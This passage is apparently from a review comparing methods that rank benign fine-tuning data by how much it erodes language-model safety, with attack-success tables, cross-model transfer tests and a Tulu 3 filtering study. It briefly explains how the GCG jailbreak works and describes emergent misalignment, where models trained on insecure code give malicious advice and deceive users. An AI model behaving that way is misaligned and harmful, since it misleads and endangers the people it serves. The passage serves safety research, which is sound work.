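Gradient matching had an average gap of 6.7 points, and nearly all of it came from Llama 3.1 on Dolly. Without that setting, the average was 0.1. In three of the six settings the gap was negative, so the examples ranked safest did more harm than those ranked riskiest.

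Llama 3.1 on Dolly was also the only setting where gradient matching ranked all five subsets correctly, with ASRs of 56.6%, 50.4%, 35.6%, 22.2% and 16.9%. Random rankings would have about a 5% chance of getting the full order right at least once in six settings, so the score was probably informative there.

Elsewhere, the ASR often rose and fell along the ranking. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the five subsets gave 3.5%, 28.9%, 38.7%, 22.4% and 15.6%, so the middle subset was the most dangerous. Alpaca showed a similar peak in the middle. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern on Dolly, where the subsets at the two ends of the ranking gave 22.4% and 11.8% and the three between them gave less than 5% each.

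The Llama 2 pattern resembles a result from He and colleagues. When they left out the safe examples, both ends of their Alpaca ranking gave an ASR of around 50%. Wang and colleagues did include safe examples, but they subtracted similarity to them twice, which may have given it too much weight. They didn't try subtracting it once.

Changing the test questions made little difference to gradient matching. The next table shows the gap for each of the three question sets, averaged over the same six settings.

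| Score | CategoricalHarmfulQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 55.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| SQSD (Aegis) | 44.5 | 55.0 | 57.0 |
| Reward model | 43.8 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| LARF | 33.8 | 34.9 | 30.5 |
| Gradient matching | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Self-Inf-N | 6.5 | −8.4 | −3.7 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.6 | −4.7 | −0.5 |

This makes it unlikely that gradient matching did badly because of one unusual set of questions. But the three columns aren't independent replications, because they come from the same rankings. Wang and colleagues also report no standard deviations, so small differences in these tables may be noise.

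### Does SQSD beat the reward model?

SQSD was the only score with a larger average gap than the reward model. In the conference abstract, Wang and colleagues write that SQSD outperforms the baselines, but this depends on which unsafe examples define the danger direction. With BeaverTails, SQSD had the larger gap in all six settings on CategoricalHarmfulQA. With Aegis, the reward model had the larger gap in four of the six, and the averages were almost equal. Switching from Aegis to BeaverTails raised SQSD's average by 10.8 points, nearly as much as its lead over the reward model.

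SQSD's gap also depends on the starting weights. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, it fell from 68.7 points to 37.3 when Wang and colleagues computed SQSD from weights where safety was less sensitive. The reward model's gap in that setting was 54.4. Wang and colleagues sometimes chose the starting checkpoint after seeing how well the scores worked, so a new user might not get the 68.7-point gap.

SQSD's advantage is clearer in the middle of the ranking. About 88% of the reward model's average gap came from the difference between the first and second subsets, compared with 58% for SQSD with BeaverTails. On Alpaca with Qwen3-8B, the reward model's first subset gave an ASR of 50.7%, and the other four gave between 6.0% and 9.8% in no particular order. SQSD put all five subsets in the right order in 9 of 12 settings on each of the other question sets, compared with the 10 of 12 mentioned earlier.

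The steep drop may have occurred because the reward model detects a small number of openly questionable examples but doesn't separate the rest. He and colleagues removed such examples with a keyword filter before scoring the data, but Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this. If some openly harmful examples remained in their data, the test would have favoured the reward model, and its 43.8 points would overstate how well it ranks truly benign data.

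Wang and colleagues ran another check that should also have favoured the reward model. They used it to grade the replies on a continuous scale, although it was also one of the methods being compared. SQSD still had the larger average gap, at 6.4 points on that scale with BeaverTails and 5.7 with Aegis, compared with 5.0 for the reward model. Gradient matching's average gap was about zero.

SQSD's ranking also held when Wang and colleagues changed the learning rate for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, but it didn't predict how much harm each subset would do. At every rate they tried, ASR fell from each subset to the next one down the ranking. But at the lowest rate, the top subset gave an ASR of only 13.9%, compared with 71.3% in the main experiment.

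### LARF, self-influence and answer length

LARF had the largest gap in any setting, 83.1 points for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, but failed completely on Llama 2. The choice of layer may partly explain this failure. Wang and colleagues searched for the most safety-sensitive layer from layer 11 upwards and chose layer 11 for Llama 2, the first in that range, so an earlier layer might have worked better. Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, didn't include Llama 2 in their main experiments.

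Self-Inf-N gave erratic results. On Alpaca, its gap was 38.4 points for Llama 3.1 and −22.9 for Qwen3-8B. Guan and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 selected examples, but with 1,000 examples its gaps for that model were close to zero on both datasets. The theory that outliers do the most damage may hold for a few extreme examples, but it doesn't seem useful for ranking a whole dataset.

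Wang and colleagues tested ranking by answer length only in an appendix, and only for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. ASR had no consistent relationship with length. The subset with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, gave the lowest ASR, 1.8%. Guan and colleagues, using a narrower test, had found that answers this short made Llama 2 very harmful. The relationship between length and harm could therefore reverse from one model to another, and this one experiment can't rule out that length works better on other models or datasets.

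### The riskiest and safest 1,000 examples

Li and colleagues compared the scores only at the top of each ranking. They trained Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the 1,000 examples each score ranked riskiest in Alpaca and, separately, in Dolly, then measured ASR on DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. Each score therefore has 18 results, but from only six combinations of model and dataset.

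Gradient matching beat random choice in 14 of the 18 results. Three of the four exceptions came from Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, where the examples it selected gave an ASR of 11.0% on DirectHarm4, about half the 22.5% for random examples. LARF's selections did more harm than gradient matching's in 17 results and tied in the other. LARF's lead averaged less than 3 points for Llama 3 on both datasets and for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca, but about 28 points in the other three combinations of model and dataset.

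Fine-tuning on the examples selected by GradSafe, another gradient method, did even more harm than fine-tuning on LARF's in two results. For Llama 3 on Dolly, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 82.0% with GradSafe, 78.5% with LARF and 75.0% with gradient matching. This is surprising because GradSafe doesn't use the dataset's answers and pairs every instruction with the word "Sure". The instructions alone must carry a lot of information about risk in Dolly, at least for that model. On Alpaca with Llama 3.1, however, GradSafe's examples were much safer than random ones.

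Zhang and colleagues used the same three models, datasets and question sets, but also compared the scores on the 1,000 examples that each score ranked safest. The table shows the top-bottom gap in points, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model and data | DataShield | LARF | Gradient matching | Llama Guard 3 | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 50.7 | 35.6 | 22.6 | 17.2 | −0.8 |
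| Llama 3, Dolly | 88.4 | 75.8 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 33.6 | 28.5 | 17.1 | 14.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 76.4 | 66.4 | 44.3 | −5.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 30.7 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 13.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 75.8 | 61.3 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 59.2 | 49.9 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

Gradient matching does much better here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Its gap is positive in every row, and it beats Llama Guard in five of the six rows, though only barely for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca. DataShield and LARF still rank the data far better than gradient matching does, and neither needs gradients.

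For the riskiest 1,000 examples, however, Llama Guard's selection did more harm than gradient matching's in 10 of 18 results. Gradient matching's selection gave a slightly higher average ASR, 48.7% compared with 46.7%, mainly because of a large lead for Llama 3.1 on Dolly. These results give little reason to prefer gradient matching for finding the most dangerous examples, since Llama Guard needs no backward pass.

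Llama Guard did worse at the safe end of the ranking. Fine-tuning on the Dolly examples it ranked safest gave ASRs between 51% and 67% on DirectHarm4. This is probably because a moderation model gives almost every harmless example a probability near zero, so the order of those examples depends on small, mostly meaningless differences. The reward model that Wang and colleagues used had less of this problem, so results from one classifier can't be generalized to all classifiers.

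### Were the "safest" examples worse than random ones?

In all nine of Zhang et al.'s results on Alpaca, fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that gradient matching ranked safest gave a lower ASR than fine-tuning on random data, but on Dolly the same method gave a higher ASR all nine times. With Llama 3, the "safest" Dolly examples led to an ASR of 55.5% on DirectHarm4, compared with 37.0% for random ones. He et al. had seen something similar on Dolly with Llama 2.

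The random figures may be too low, which would exaggerate this apparent failure. On Dolly, the examples that Llama Guard and GradSafe ranked safest also gave a higher ASR than random data in all nine results, and it would be odd for three such different scores all to rank unusually dangerous examples as safest. If the failure is real, it is serious, since a developer might train on those examples because of their low scores.

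Li and colleagues report a much higher random baseline for Dolly. The Dolly examples that gradient matching ranked "safest" did more harm than that baseline in only three of the nine results, all for Llama 3 and by less than 4 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately, but it suggests that these examples were about as harmful as random ones for Llama 3 and somewhat safer for the other two models.

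Gradient matching still did much worse than the hidden-state methods at this end of the ranking, and that comparison doesn't depend on the random figures. Fine-tuning on the Dolly examples it ranked safest gave ASRs of 31.5% to 55.5% on DirectHarm4, depending on the model. The ranges were 5.5% to 19.3% for LARF's safest examples and 2.0% to 10.2% for DataShield's.

### Signs of errors in the tables

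Several other figures from Zhang and colleagues look like copying or typing errors:

- The random results on HEx-PHI are identical for Alpaca and Dolly in all three models (9.66%, 5.17% and 9.31%). Three exact matches between different training datasets are very unlikely.
- All 18 of SEAL's "safest" figures, mentioned earlier, equal the ones that Li and colleagues give for its riskiest examples.
- For Qwen2.5 on Alpaca, gradient matching's riskiest examples have an ASR of 6.55% on HEx-PHI and SEAL's have 15.17%. Li and colleagues give 6.55% for SEAL, so the two entries may have changed places.
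- One DataShield result on DirectHarm4 is 10.20%. With 400 questions, the ASR can only be a multiple of 0.25%.

Li and colleagues report HarmBench ASRs before fine-tuning of 9.5% for Llama 3 and 3.5% for Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues report the same two figures with the models reversed, so one group may have switched the labels.

None of these errors would remove the large lead of LARF and DataShield over gradient matching, but they make it risky to rely on a difference of a few points or a count such as 10 wins out of 18. The comparison with random data on Dolly is the most doubtful result because it depends on the row with the clearest signs of a mistake.

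### One model, three studies

All three groups tested gradient matching on Llama 3.1 with both datasets, so readers can check their results for that model against each other.

The results on Dolly broadly agree. Using HEx-PHI, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 54.5 points between the top- and bottom-ranked examples, and Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 42.1 points. Li and colleagues found that the examples ranked riskiest caused more safety loss than random ones on two question sets and half a point less on the third.

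The score was much weaker on Alpaca. The gap on HEx-PHI was 1.7 points for Wang and colleagues and 10.7 for Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues found that the examples ranked riskiest were safer than random ones. Alpaca was the easier dataset in the original experiments with Llama 2, so a good result on a dataset with one model doesn't show that the score will work on that dataset with another.

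The Alpaca results also show how much can depend on the implementation. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both computed gradients over the first ten tokens of each answer, selected 1,000 examples for Llama 3.1, and used the same judge. On DirectHarm4, Li and colleagues' selection gave an ASR of 11.0% and Zhang and colleagues' gave 28.5%, while their random baselines were much closer, at 22.5% and 26.3%. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that gradient matching ranks Alpaca backwards, and the second that it works slightly better than chance.

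### Similar examples without harmful anchors

Comparing training data with harmful examples may be unnecessary. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of similar training examples. They took the hidden states that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced for Alpaca and sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. The clusters mostly matched question formats. The researchers picked one that contained requests for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy, and fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from it.

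This did 15.7% more harm than training on the 100 examples closest to a set of harmful ones. On Dolly, a cluster of short lists and sorting tasks did 16.3% more harm than the examples closest to the harmful set. Hsiung and colleagues probably mean percentage points, since they use percentages that way elsewhere. They suggest that a model overfits when its training examples are very similar, and that this weakens its refusals.

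The result is evidence against the idea that benign data is dangerous because it is close to harmful data. It is weaker evidence about gradients, because the competing score was hidden-state similarity without safe examples. On Alpaca, hidden-state similarity was the stronger of the two original scores, so beating it is impressive. On Dolly, it was much weaker than gradient matching, and a lead of 16 points over it might not have been enough to beat the gradient selection.

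Clustering also doesn't indicate which of the 20 clusters is dangerous. Hsiung and colleagues chose the list cluster knowing that He and colleagues had found many lists among the most harmful examples, so their method was closer to a rule about format than a new risk score. A fairer test would be to fine-tune on each of the 20 clusters separately and check whether the tightest ones reduce safety the most.

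Rankings might change between models because safety loss can depend on how similar a model's safety training examples are to the fine-tuning data. In their main experiments, Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained models, using safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data for later fine-tuning. Models trained on the similar examples usually lost more safety. After fine-tuning on chat summaries, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on 5,000 safety examples gave harmful answers to 80.3% of requests when those examples were similar and 70.0% when they were dissimilar.

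The effect wasn't entirely consistent. In one test with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca did more harm after random safety training (56.3%) than after similar safety training (48.3%). But if the general pattern is right, the same benign dataset can be riskier for one model than for another because of how each learned to refuse. Only a score computed from the model, not just the text, could detect that difference.

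### Was the test fair to gradient matching?

The later groups compared gradient matching with their own new methods, and none reproduced the original conditions. In the original study, He et al. fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 100 examples for 25 steps and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. Wang et al. used LoRA on 1,000 examples for about 1,250 steps, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Zhang et al. also used LoRA and Llama Guard 3, but trained for about 190 steps.

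Some of these differences could easily make the score a worse predictor, because its single-step estimate should get less accurate over longer training. Wang and colleagues also don't mention limiting the gradient to the first ten tokens of the answer, which He and colleagues found more informative.

The size of the subsets may matter most. Gradient matching might be good at finding the 100 most dangerous examples but poor at ranking the next 900. Wang and colleagues use 5,000 examples from each dataset by default. If they drew their subsets from a random pool of that size, it would contain only about ten of the 100 highest-scoring examples in Alpaca. When Guan and colleagues used 100 examples and the official code, the score clearly beat random choice on both Alpaca and Dolly. But a developer who wants to remove a fifth of a dataset needs a score that ranks examples well beyond the top 100,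 and the larger subsets test that better.

The choice of judge probably isn't the main reason for the weak results. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench, the same model and questions as in the original experiments. Their top gradient selection from Alpaca gave an ASR of 14.0%, compared with 66.5% originally. The original judge was already fairly strict, so a stricter judge can't easily explain the drop. Their training was also strong enough to make the model unsafe, since SQSD's top subset with the Aegis direction gave 53.3% and the reward model's top subset gave 35.0%. The examples selected by their version of gradient matching were less dangerous.

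Batch size doesn't explain it either. He et al. found that smaller batches did more harm on GSM8K, and both later groups used batches smaller than the original 20. Both 2026 papers used reimplementations of LARF as well as gradient matching, and LARF still did much better on most of the newer models.

These results also don't cover every gradient score. SQSD, which compares gradients with whole training runs instead of ten anchor examples, did well. Reddy and colleagues found that their newer gradient score beat both gradient matching and an LLM judge, but they tested it by filtering data rather than selecting the riskiest and safest examples.

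Results from He and colleagues' own experiments make it more plausible that small implementation changes could weaken gradient matching. In one set of runs on Llama 2, reducing the harmful anchors from ten to five lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on the top selection from 54.8% to 17.1%. Using the first five tokens of each answer instead of ten gave 44.8%. In another set, with anchors about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the ASR was 40.2%, and it fell to 24.1% when the safe anchors included varied explanations but no standard refusals. Someone applying the score to a new model would have to make these choices again, usually without test results to guide them.

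## Do scores from one model predict the effect on another?

Someone who wants risk scores for a new model can either recompute them with that model, as most of the studies so far did, or reuse a ranking from another model. Reuse would save a lot of computation, because one group could score a dataset with a small model and publish the ranking. It might also be the only option for customers who fine-tune a closed model through a provider, since computing gradients or hidden states requires access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of DataShield.

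Applying one model's gradient scores to another also tests why the scores work. If they work by measuring how each example would change a particular model, the ranking should be less accurate for a different model. If it is just as accurate, it probably reflects features of the data that affect most models in the same way. A score based on the text alone, such as BM25 or a reward model's score, might detect those features too, and it gives the same ranking whichever model is fine-tuned.

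### Llama 2's selections in other models

He and colleagues used each of their scores to select 100 Alpaca examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned three other models on each selection: the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the newer Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B. They also fine-tuned the 13B model on the Dolly selections. The table shows the average ASR (%) over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The Llama-2-7B rows repeat the original results for comparison.

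| Model fine-tuned | Data | Random 100 | Hidden-state selection | Gradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 13.0 (8.6) | 71.0 (2.0) | 66.5 (5.5) |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 28.8 (8.5) | 71.8 (3.6) | 61.8 (4.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 25.9 (3.4) | 57.0 (9.5) | 43.3 (11.3) |
| Gemma 7B | Alpaca | 34.2 (8.0) | 49.3 (5.1) | 48.8 (7.5) |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 8.2 (5.0) | 31.8 (6.0) | 53.3 (17.4) |
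| Llama-2-13B | Dolly | 19.7 (13.4) | 63.1 (7.1) | 64.3 (6.7) |

Both selections did more harm than random examples in every new model, so some of the risk carries over. But the gap was smaller in models less similar to the original. On Alpaca, the gradient selection beat random choice by 53.5 points on Llama-2-7B, 33.0 on Llama-2-13B, 17.4 on Llama 3 and 14.6 on Gemma. Part of the decline comes from the random examples, which did more harm to the new models than to the original. Gemma's training also used a lower learning rate, which usually does less damage.

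On Alpaca, the hidden-state selection transferred to other models at least as well as the gradient selection. It led by 10.0 points on Llama-2-13B and 13.7 on Llama 3, and the two were level on Gemma. The lead on Llama 3 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than 13.7 points.

The results on Dolly are more surprising. The gradient selection's lead over the hidden-state selection fell from 21.5 points on Llama-2-7B to 1.2 when He and colleagues trained the 13B model on the same two sets of examples. The hidden-state selection did twice as much harm to the 13B model as to the 7B model used to choose it. The original lead may therefore have depended as much on Llama-2-7B as on the relative merits of the two scores.

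He and colleagues trained the new models only on the 100 examples ranked riskiest, not on those ranked safest, so their results don't show whether somebody could use Llama 2's scores to choose safe data for Llama 3. They also didn't recompute the scores with the new models, which would have shown how much less accurate the reused scores are. Nor did they test their keyword searches on the new models. The hidden-state selection from Alpaca consisted entirely of lists, so training on examples found by searching for list-style answers might have harmed Llama 3 just as much.

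Guan and colleagues tried reusing scores on more models, but with a weaker comparison. They selected 100 examples by Self-Inf-N with Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned six other models on them: Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B and the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. They report that these models became much less safe than before fine-tuning. Random benign data can have the same effect, but their discussion of these results doesn't compare the selected examples with random ones. That comparison matters most for the two largest models, which Guan and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.002. This is 20 times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used and 40 times the rate in the main SQSD experiments, and almost any data might do damage at that rate.

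Guan and colleagues give a random baseline for Qwen2 in an appendix. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Qwen2 scored 1.63 after fine-tuning on random examples, 3.05 on examples chosen by gradient matching and 3.22 on examples chosen by Self-Inf-N. But Guan and colleagues don't say whether they used Qwen2 or Llama 2 to compute the selection scores, so this could be a test of either reusing Llama 2's scores or recomputing them with Qwen2.

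### SQSD across families, sizes and training methods

Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test by reusing whole rankings, not just the top examples. They computed SQSD with one model, then ran their usual five-subset test on another. In the last row of the table, the model stays the same, but the scores come from LoRA gradients and the training is full fine-tuning. The figures are ASRs (%) on CategoricalHarmfulQA, and the gap is in percentage points.

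| Scores from | Model fine-tuned | Data | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.55 | 27.27 | 6.55 | 3.82 | 1.64 | 40.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.64 | 71.09 | 33.64 | 28.36 | 28.00 | 51.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.09 | 22.18 | 9.82 | 9.82 | 7.09 | 48.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.91 | 9.82 | 8.00 | 2.55 | 2.00 | 26.91 |
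| Qwen3-8B (LoRA) | Qwen3-8B (full fine-tuning) | Dolly | 10.73 | 7.82 | 5.27 | 3.82 | 2.55 | 8.18 |

The order held in every row, except for a tie between the third and fourth subsets on Qwen3-14B. This is much better than chance, since a random ranking would put five subsets in the right order only one time in 120. But four of the five rows use Qwen3-8B's scores for Dolly, so the table tests only two rankings. If the Dolly ranking mostly separates one kind of question from another, it could work on many models for that reason alone.

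Some evidence suggests that scores from one model might predict the effect on another. When Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly's examples with three different models, the riskiest 1,000 had much the same mix of task types each time. A ranking based on Dolly's task labels, without any gradients, might therefore carry over fairly well between models.

Using Qwen3-8B's scores to select Dolly examples for Llama 3.1 barely changed the effect of the examples ranked riskiest, but those ranked safest produced a much less safe model. The riskiest examples gave an ASR of 79.6%, compared with 79.8% when Llama 3.1 scored the data itself. The safest gave 28.0%, compared with 4.7%. In the other direction, using Llama 3.1's scores for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca reduced the gap between the riskiest and safest subsets by only 6.7 points, and the safest subset was still very safe.

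Wang and colleagues conclude that SQSD measures a risk that doesn't depend on the model's architecture. But SQSD is the only score they applied across models, so the table can't show that gradient-based scores transfer better than a score that takes less compute.

The first two rows can be roughly compared with the reward model's fixed ranking in their main experiments. On Qwen3-8B with Alpaca, the reward model had a gap of 43.8 points, compared with 40.9 for the reused SQSD scores. On Llama 3.1 with Dolly, the figures were 47.5 and 51.6. The averages are almost equal (45.6 and 46.3), so reuse seems to remove SQSD's lead in separating the two ends of the ranking. SQSD still did better on the subsets in between. It ordered all five subsets correctly in both cases, and the reward model did so in neither.

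The results for larger models include no such comparison, but they show that a ranking can hold across models even when the amount of harm differs. The riskiest Dolly subset gave an ASR of 71.3% on Qwen3-8B, 55.1% on Qwen3-14B and 28.9% on Qwen3-32B. Using the 8B results to predict the 32B ones would have put the subsets in the right order but overestimated this ASR by 42 points. Three sizes from one family aren't enough to establish that larger models are generally more resistant, and in He and colleagues' experiments the 13B model was no safer than the 7B one.

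The full fine-tuning row is the least informative. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the LoRA learning rate, and even the riskiest subset raised ASR to only 10.7%. The two safest subsets differ by just 7 harmful replies across the 550 questions in CategoricalHarmfulQA. Each subset had only one training run, so the order among the lower-risk subsets could be partly luck.

### When a fixed ranking misses something

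Llama Guard also gives every model the same ranking, so the three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments trained on the same examples. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe led to an ASR on DirectHarm4 of 82.5% for Llama 3 and 80.0% for Qwen2.5, but only 40.8% for Llama 3.1. Gradient matching, recomputed for Llama 3.1, selected 1,000 Dolly examples that led to an ASR of 75.8%, so the 40.8% wasn't simply because Llama 3.1 was harder to damage.

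On Alpaca, Llama Guard's fixed selection harmed Llama 3.1 more than gradient matching's did, even though a model's own gradients ought to help in a case like this. A different classifier might also have avoided the failure on Dolly, since the examples that Wang and colleagues' reward model ranked riskiest harmed Llama 3.1 more than gradient matching's did. Models do differ in which examples harm them most, but the advantage of recomputing a gradient score for each model depends on the dataset and on the fixed ranking it is compared with.

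### A test with insecure code

The experiments above test whether examples that harm one model also harm another. Reddy and colleagues studied a less direct connection called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and deceived users in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

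If gradients reveal why this happens, training on insecure code should move the weights in a direction that also makes these broader harmful replies more probable. Reddy and colleagues tested this with two models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral Small 24B. The test had three steps:

1. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and used Anthropic's Claude 5 Opus to pick out the clearly misaligned replies.
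2. They computed SimpleLoRIF gradients for these replies, for 6,000 examples of insecure code and for 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code.
3. They scored each code example by the average similarity of its gradient to those of the misaligned replies, and checked whether insecure code scored higher than secure code.

They measured the separation with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. If two insecure examples score 5 and 3 and two secure ones score 4 and 1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means that every insecure example scores higher than every secure one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the secure examples tend to score higher.

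With the fine-tuned models, insecure code scored higher than secure code in about 60% of pairs for Qwen (AUC 0.604) and 87% for Mistral (AUC 0.865). The Mistral result is strong evidence that gradients can link two kinds of text with almost nothing in common on the surface. Word matching would be unlikely to connect a careless file permission in a program with a reply about AI ruling over humans.

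Reddy and colleagues didn't compare gradients with any simpler method, so their test doesn't show that gradients are the best way to find the harmful data. A program that scans code for security flaws might separate the two sets almost perfectly. It wouldn't explain the connection to the misaligned replies, but it could be enough for a developer who only wanted to remove the insecure code.

### Changing the model that computes the gradients

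Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with the original models, which had not been trained on insecure code, and also swapped the misaligned replies between the two families. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the misaligned replies | Before insecure-code training | After insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
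| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

After the insecure-code training, Mistral's gradients separated insecure from secure code almost as well with Qwen's replies as with Mistral's own. Qwen's gradients with Mistral's replies gave an AUC of 0.247. This is further from 0.5 than Qwen's original 0.604, so the gradients still carried a signal, but it was reversed. Secure code scored higher in about three quarters of the pairs, so a filter based on these scores would have removed the secure code first. The user could not have detected the reversal from the scores alone.

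The AUC also varied with model size. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models without the insecure-code training, it was 0.507 for the model with 0.5 billion (0.5B) parameters, 0.549 for 3B, 0.573 for 7B, 0.590 for 14B and 0.552 for 32B. Reddy and colleagues take the drop at 32B as a sign that smaller models may sometimes give a sharper signal than larger ones. The 7B and 14B models did have higher AUCs than the 32B model, but the 0.5B model's AUC was barely distinguishable from chance, since random variation alone could easily move the AUC by 0.01 with 6,000 examples of each kind.

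These results seem to conflict with SafeTulu, the filtered version of Tulu 3 that Reddy and colleagues made for several families of models with gradients from a 0.6B model. They suggest that ordinary safety loss is more directly related to harmful answers than insecure code is, so its signal may depend less on the model. This is plausible, but they didn't run a test that varies only how direct the connection is.

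### Explaining a failure and forecasting one

A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset has only the original model. For the insecure code, the original model's scores give an AUC of 0.552 with Qwen, a real but very weak signal, and 0.431 with Mistral, slightly worse than chance. The 0.865 comes from a model that has already gone through the training the developer is considering.

Even the figures from before training probably overstate how well the method would forecast harm. The misaligned replies in those tests apparently came from the fine-tuned models, since the original models showed no emergent misalignment. A developer would have to guess in advance what kind of harmful replies the training might cause, and the guess could be wrong.

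The training itself may produce part of the signal. Once a model has learned to write insecure code, secure answers become less probable, so a training step on secure code would push the weights back towards their starting values and tend to undo the broader misalignment. Secure code would then score low against the misaligned replies because it reverses the earlier training. Reddy and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the large rise in Mistral's AUC.

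A signal that appears only after training can still be useful. If a fine-tuned model turns out to be unsafe, its gradients could help the developer find the examples responsible, remove them and fine-tune the original model again. But forecasting requires a score that works before the model is trained on the data.

SQSD falls in between because of its pilot run. For the Dolly rankings, the pilot run used Dolly examples, possibly including some that SQSD later ranked. But Wang and colleagues also used pilot runs on Dolly to rank Alpaca for Qwen3-8B and Llama 2, and still found large gaps between the top- and bottom-ranked examples. SQSD can therefore rank data that the pilot model hasn't trained on.

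Reusing scores from one model on another makes the test closer to a true forecast. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly for Qwen3-32B, they used a pilot run on the 8B model, and the 32B model had not seen any of the data. They chose some pilot checkpoints after seeing how well the scores worked, as they did for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, and reuse provides a check on this practice. If they used the same scores for the transfer test, the correct ordering on Qwen3-8B is better evidence than the one on Llama 3.1.

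## Does filtering by gradient score beat simpler filters?

In one large filtering test on mostly benign data, a gradient score beat both random removal and an LLM judge. However, the judge was weaker than it first appears, and the older gradient score of He and colleagues barely helped as a filter. On datasets with planted or mislabelled harmful examples, gradient methods ranged from excellent to barely better than random. None of the studies compared a gradient filter with word matching or a text encoder.

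### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest test, in October 2026. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 with SimpleLoRIF, using gradients from Qwen3 0.6B, and removed the highest-scoring 20% to make a dataset they call SafeTulu. They made three comparison datasets by instead removing a random 20%, the 20% that an LLM judge (Qwen3 8B) rated least safe, or the 20% with the highest bidirectional scores by He and colleagues' formula. They then fine-tuned four models larger than Qwen3 0.6B on each of these datasets and on all of Tulu 3, training every combination three times with different random seeds.

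In their main safety test, Reddy and colleagues attacked each model with a jailbreak called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string of exclamation marks to each harmful request, then changes the string over 500 steps to make the model more likely to start complying. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and judged the replies with the HarmBench classifier. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR, %), with standard errors in brackets.

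| Model | No filter | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues' score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 (0.7) | 52.0 (2.1) | 47.3 (1.2) | 46.3 (2.6) | 37.0 (1.5) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 (1.5) | 40.0 (0.6) | 39.0 (1.6) | 35.3 (2.0) | 30.3 (0.3) |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 (0.3) | 48.0 (1.0) | 46.3 (2.3) | 49.0 (1.2) | 41.3 (2.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 (0.3) | 9.7 (0.7) | 8.7 (0.7) | 9.3 (0.7) | 7.0 (0.6) |
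| Average | 36.4 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 28.9 |

SimpleLoRIF gave the lowest ASR on all four models. Compared with random removal, its ASR was lower by 15.0 points on Qwen, 9.7 on the small Llama, 6.7 on Olmo and 2.7 on the 8B model. Random removal didn't lower the average ASR, so training on less data can't explain the improvement. The abstract's "up to 22%" reduction is relative, since Qwen's ASR fell 10.7 points, from 47.7% to 37.0%.

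The older gradient score did about as well as the judge, and its average was only 1.4 points below the unfiltered data's. On Olmo, it gave the highest ASR of all. The choice of gradient score therefore mattered more here than the choice between the older score and the judge. Reddy and colleagues didn't test the differences between the two gradient scores one at a time, so it isn't clear which differences helped.

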